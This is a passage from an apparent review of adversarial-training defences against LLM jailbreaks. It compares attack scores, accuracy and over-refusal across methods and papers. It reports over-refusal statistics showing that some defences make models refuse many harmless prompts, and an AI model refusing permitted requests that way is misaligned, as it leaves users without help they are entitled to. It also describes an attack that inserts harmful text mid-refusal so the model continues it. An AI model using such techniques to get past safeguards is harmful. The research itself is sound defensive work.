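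They also varied the length of the shifts on Qwen. Protection improved as the length rose from 5 to 15, but beyond 15 it got slightly worse and over-refusal clearly increased. This is direct evidence that training with shifts that are too long can make a model more cautious without making it safer. The best length was 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama and Mistral.

### Five methods on three models

In the main comparison, the first seven rows for each model show average StrongREJECT scores on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The code-based attack disguises a request as a programming task. AlpacaEval is the share of answers that a judge prefers to the original model's. Accuracy is averaged over ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

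| Model and test | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | DAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | |
| GCG | 49.94 | 6.90 | 6.24 | 4.98 | 4.01 | 1.32 |
| TAP | 34.31 | 17.74 | 15.05 | 16.37 | 12.65 | 11.57 |
| AutoDAN | 38.81 | 6.92 | 4.47 | 5.50 | 6.61 | 2.18 |
| GPTFuzz | 25.68 | 7.55 | 6.81 | 5.34 | 6.71 | 1.79 |
| Few-shot | 18.27 | 5.78 | 4.83 | 5.02 | 5.57 | 1.67 |
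| Other languages | 15.78 | 6.42 | 5.88 | 5.61 | 6.03 | 3.66 |
| Code-based | 23.34 | 19.87 | 18.94 | 20.16 | 19.42 | 6.33 |
| OR-Bench refused (%) | 5.58 | 21.51 | 16.72 | 18.09 | 15.35 | 12.48 |
| AlpacaEval (%) | 50 | 47.47 | 46.89 | 48.24 | 47.26 | 48.53 |
| Accuracy (%) | 79.4 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | | |
| GCG | 29.79 | 4.54 | 5.66 | 3.97 | 3.33 | 2.15 |
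| TAP | 21.20 | 7.82 | 9.09 | 8.84 | 7.67 | 6.28 |
| AutoDAN | 3.04 | 1.12 | 1.64 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| GPTFuzz | 11.44 | 2.54 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| Few-shot | 12.16 | 6.75 | 8.21 | 7.59 | 6.84 | 7.48 |
| Other languages | 9.97 | 4.21 | 4.58 | 4.33 | 4.12 | 3.45 |
| Code-based | 22.34 | 19.24 | 18.73 | 19.11 | 18.96 | 8.32 |
| OR-Bench refused (%) | 9.97 | 38.44 | 29.87 | 32.33 | 27.43 | 19.52 |
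| AlpacaEval (%) | 50 | 46.31 | 47.74 | 48.58 | 47.82 | 47.55 |
| Accuracy (%) | 63.9 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | | | |
| GCG | 63.34 | 9.73 | 8.89 | 8.21 | 7.94 | 3.15 |
| TAP | 65.49 | 19.27 | 17.56 | 18.34 | 14.08 | 11.24 |
| AutoDAN | 74.67 | 7.40 | 6.96 | 6.58 | 6.21 | 0.30 |
| GPTFuzz | 51.34 | 9.58 | 10.34 | 9.86 | 9.11 | 3.98 |
| Few-shot | 40.59 | 9.10 | 8.05 | 8.42 | 7.96 | 3.24 |
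| Other languages | 34.48 | 11.26 | 10.74 | 10.19 | 9.87 | 6.20 |
| Code-based | 25.87 | 22.81 | 22.34 | 21.96 | 21.41 | 8.88 |
| OR-Bench refused (%) | 1.21 | 4.67 | 3.63 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 4.15 |
| AlpacaEval (%) | 50 | 47.02 | 47.88 | 46.97 | 48.15 | 48.47 |
| Accuracy (%) | 58.1 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Target-free LAT had the lowest attack score of the five methods in 20 of 21 comparisons. Its advantage was clearest on the code-based attack, where the other four methods barely reduced the score. On Llama, this attack accounts for about three-quarters of the total gap between target-free LAT and DAT. Targeted LAT lowered the translation attack's score by more than half on all three models, so translation was not a special weakness of that method.

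The table also shows how DAT does against attacks that LLaDA didn't generate. DAT did better than targeted LAT in 19 of 21 comparisons, but mostly by less than two points. So the drop from 94% to 36% in Hu and colleagues' experiments seems to overstate how much DAT helps against other attacks.

On Llama, targeted LAT raised refusals of OR-Bench's harmless prompts from 9.97% to 38.44% and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Target-free LAT raised refusals to 19.52% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On Mistral, refusals did not exceed 5% with any method, and on Qwen, every method lowered accuracy by between 2.6 and 5.4 points. The combination of small accuracy losses and large increases in refusals is clear on Llama, weaker on Qwen and almost absent on Mistral.

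Chen and colleagues included 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts in the training data and kept them separate from the test prompts. Training on the same kind of prompt should lower the measured over-refusal. The paper specifies the same adapter settings for all five methods but not whether the baselines were also trained on those prompts. If they were not, target-free LAT had an advantage on OR-Bench.

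Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, seek variety in the model's defences rather than in the adversary. Their program finds a refusal direction, removes it from every layer and token, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction and removes both, and so on. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the k directions found so far, each activation becomes

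$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The model has to learn a new way to refuse each time. On average, six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts. However, the retain data included 200 prompts from XSTest, which was also used to test over-refusal. The paper's baselines again show over-refusal without an adversary. Plain refusal training cut the share of XSTest prompts that Llama-2-7B answered from 72% to 30%, while its average score on general accuracy tests fell by only 1.5 points.

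### Harmful text in the middle of an answer

Targeted LAT applies its shifts only to the request, so training leaves the model's own answer undisturbed. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attack the answer instead. They insert a short piece of harmful text at a random point in a refusal and have the model continue from there. This succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, so a model can begin by refusing and still go on to give harmful help. The attacker needs control over the text of the reply, as with prefilled answers.

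Their explanation is that language models tend to continue whatever they have started. Once a refusal is under way, even a model without safety training can predict the rest, so training on those later tokens changes the model little. If the model already gives the next token probability p, the gradient from that position is at most proportional to √(2(1−p)), which is 0.2 when p is 0.98. But the average probabilities they measured later in replies were nearer 0.5, where this factor is 1 and the bound implies no reduction. The argument is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, but it doesn't prove that finding at realistic probabilities.

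The defence searches for the worst place to insert the text. For each harmful request, the program cuts the refusal at 32 random points and adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. It scores every resulting state s by

$$\Phi(s)=\frac1T\log P_\theta(r_{\text{next}}\mid s)-\max_{c\in C}\frac{1}{|c|}\log P_\theta(c\mid s)$$

Here r_next is the next T tokens of the harmful answer, and C is a set of four short refusal openings. A high score means the model is more likely to continue the harmful text than to return to refusing. The program picks the state with the highest score and trains the model to refuse from there, alongside ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions. This is adversarial training over a short list of real token sequences, so it needs no gradient search.

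The next table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent, for harmful text of 25 and 100 tokens. The middle row gives results for training on prefilled answers, the method Qi and colleagues had proposed.

| Training | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | Prefilled, 25 tokens | Prefilled, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Prefilled answers | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
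| Worst insertion | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

Training on prefilled answers protected only partly against insertions. Training on insertions protected against long prefilled answers about as well as training on prefilled answers did, though it did worse on Gemma, where those attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time compared with 22.6%. It also reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 34.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1.0%, although neither attack was used in training. These reductions are measured against the original model, so ordinary refusal training might account for much of them.

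Lyu and colleagues count an insertion or prefilled attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contain no phrase from a list of refusals. This would count gibberish as a successful attack and a reply that apologised before helping as a failed one. They report no test of accuracy or over-refusal, so the effect of this kind of training on either is unknown.

### The same baseline in different papers

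In these comparisons, the researchers who proposed a method also tested the competing methods, and their own usually did better. Several groups tested a LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their measurements can be compared. Yu and colleagues, *MixAT* and Hu and colleagues all used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, but the model that Le and colleagues tested may come from a separate training run. Each cell gives the original model's result, then the LAT model's, in percent.

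| Tested by | GCG | PAIR | MMLU | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 19.7 → 0.9 | 8.9 → 3.3 | 63.8 → 61.3 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 27.1 → 9.1 | 29.9 → 20.7 | 65.9 → 63.8 | 97.2 → 98.0 |
| *MixAT* | 47.5 → 0.0 | 67.5 → 20.0 | 60.8 → 58.3 | 98.0 → 63.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | 39 → 9 | 30 → 15 | 63.8 → 61.9 | 66.0 → 44.4 |
| Le and colleagues | 27 → 0 | 25 → 2 | 63.0 → 61.3 | – |

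The groups found similar drops in accuracy, with MMLU falling by 1.7 to 2.5 points every time even though the starting scores differed by up to five points. They disagree on most other results. PAIR's success rate on the unmodified original model ranges from 8.9% to 67.5%, which can only reflect chance or differences in the requests, the attack's settings or the judge. On XSTest, LAT appears to do no harm, lower the score by 22 points or lower it by 34, depending on the group. The original model's score also differs by more than 30 points between groups, so much of this disagreement must come from how they prompted the models or recognised refusals.

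Numerical precision may also matter. *MixAT* evaluated models with weights rounded to 4 bits, which made them slightly more robust and less capable. Chance matters more. In three runs against one released CAT model, the same set of attacks succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests, and the success rate of PAIR, one of those attacks, ranged from 5% to 42.5%.

Results also vary with how a baseline is retrained, so a method that beats a poorly tuned LAT model may not beat a well-tuned one. The MixAT paper reports that retraining LAT with its public code did not reproduce the released model's robustness. The retrained model was easier to attack and refused fewer harmless prompts, as we would expect from weaker training, but it also lost more accuracy. In one LAT run on Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests. Another run reduced that to 52.5% but scored 22.9% on MMLU, which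 is below chance.

On OR-Bench, Chen and colleagues found refusal rates within about six points of Yi and colleagues' for the original Llama 3 and for the versions trained with ReFAT and with targeted LAT. But for Mistral-7B, Yi and colleagues found rates of 22.5% for the original and 45.7% with ReFAT, while Chen and colleagues found 1.2% and 3.6%.
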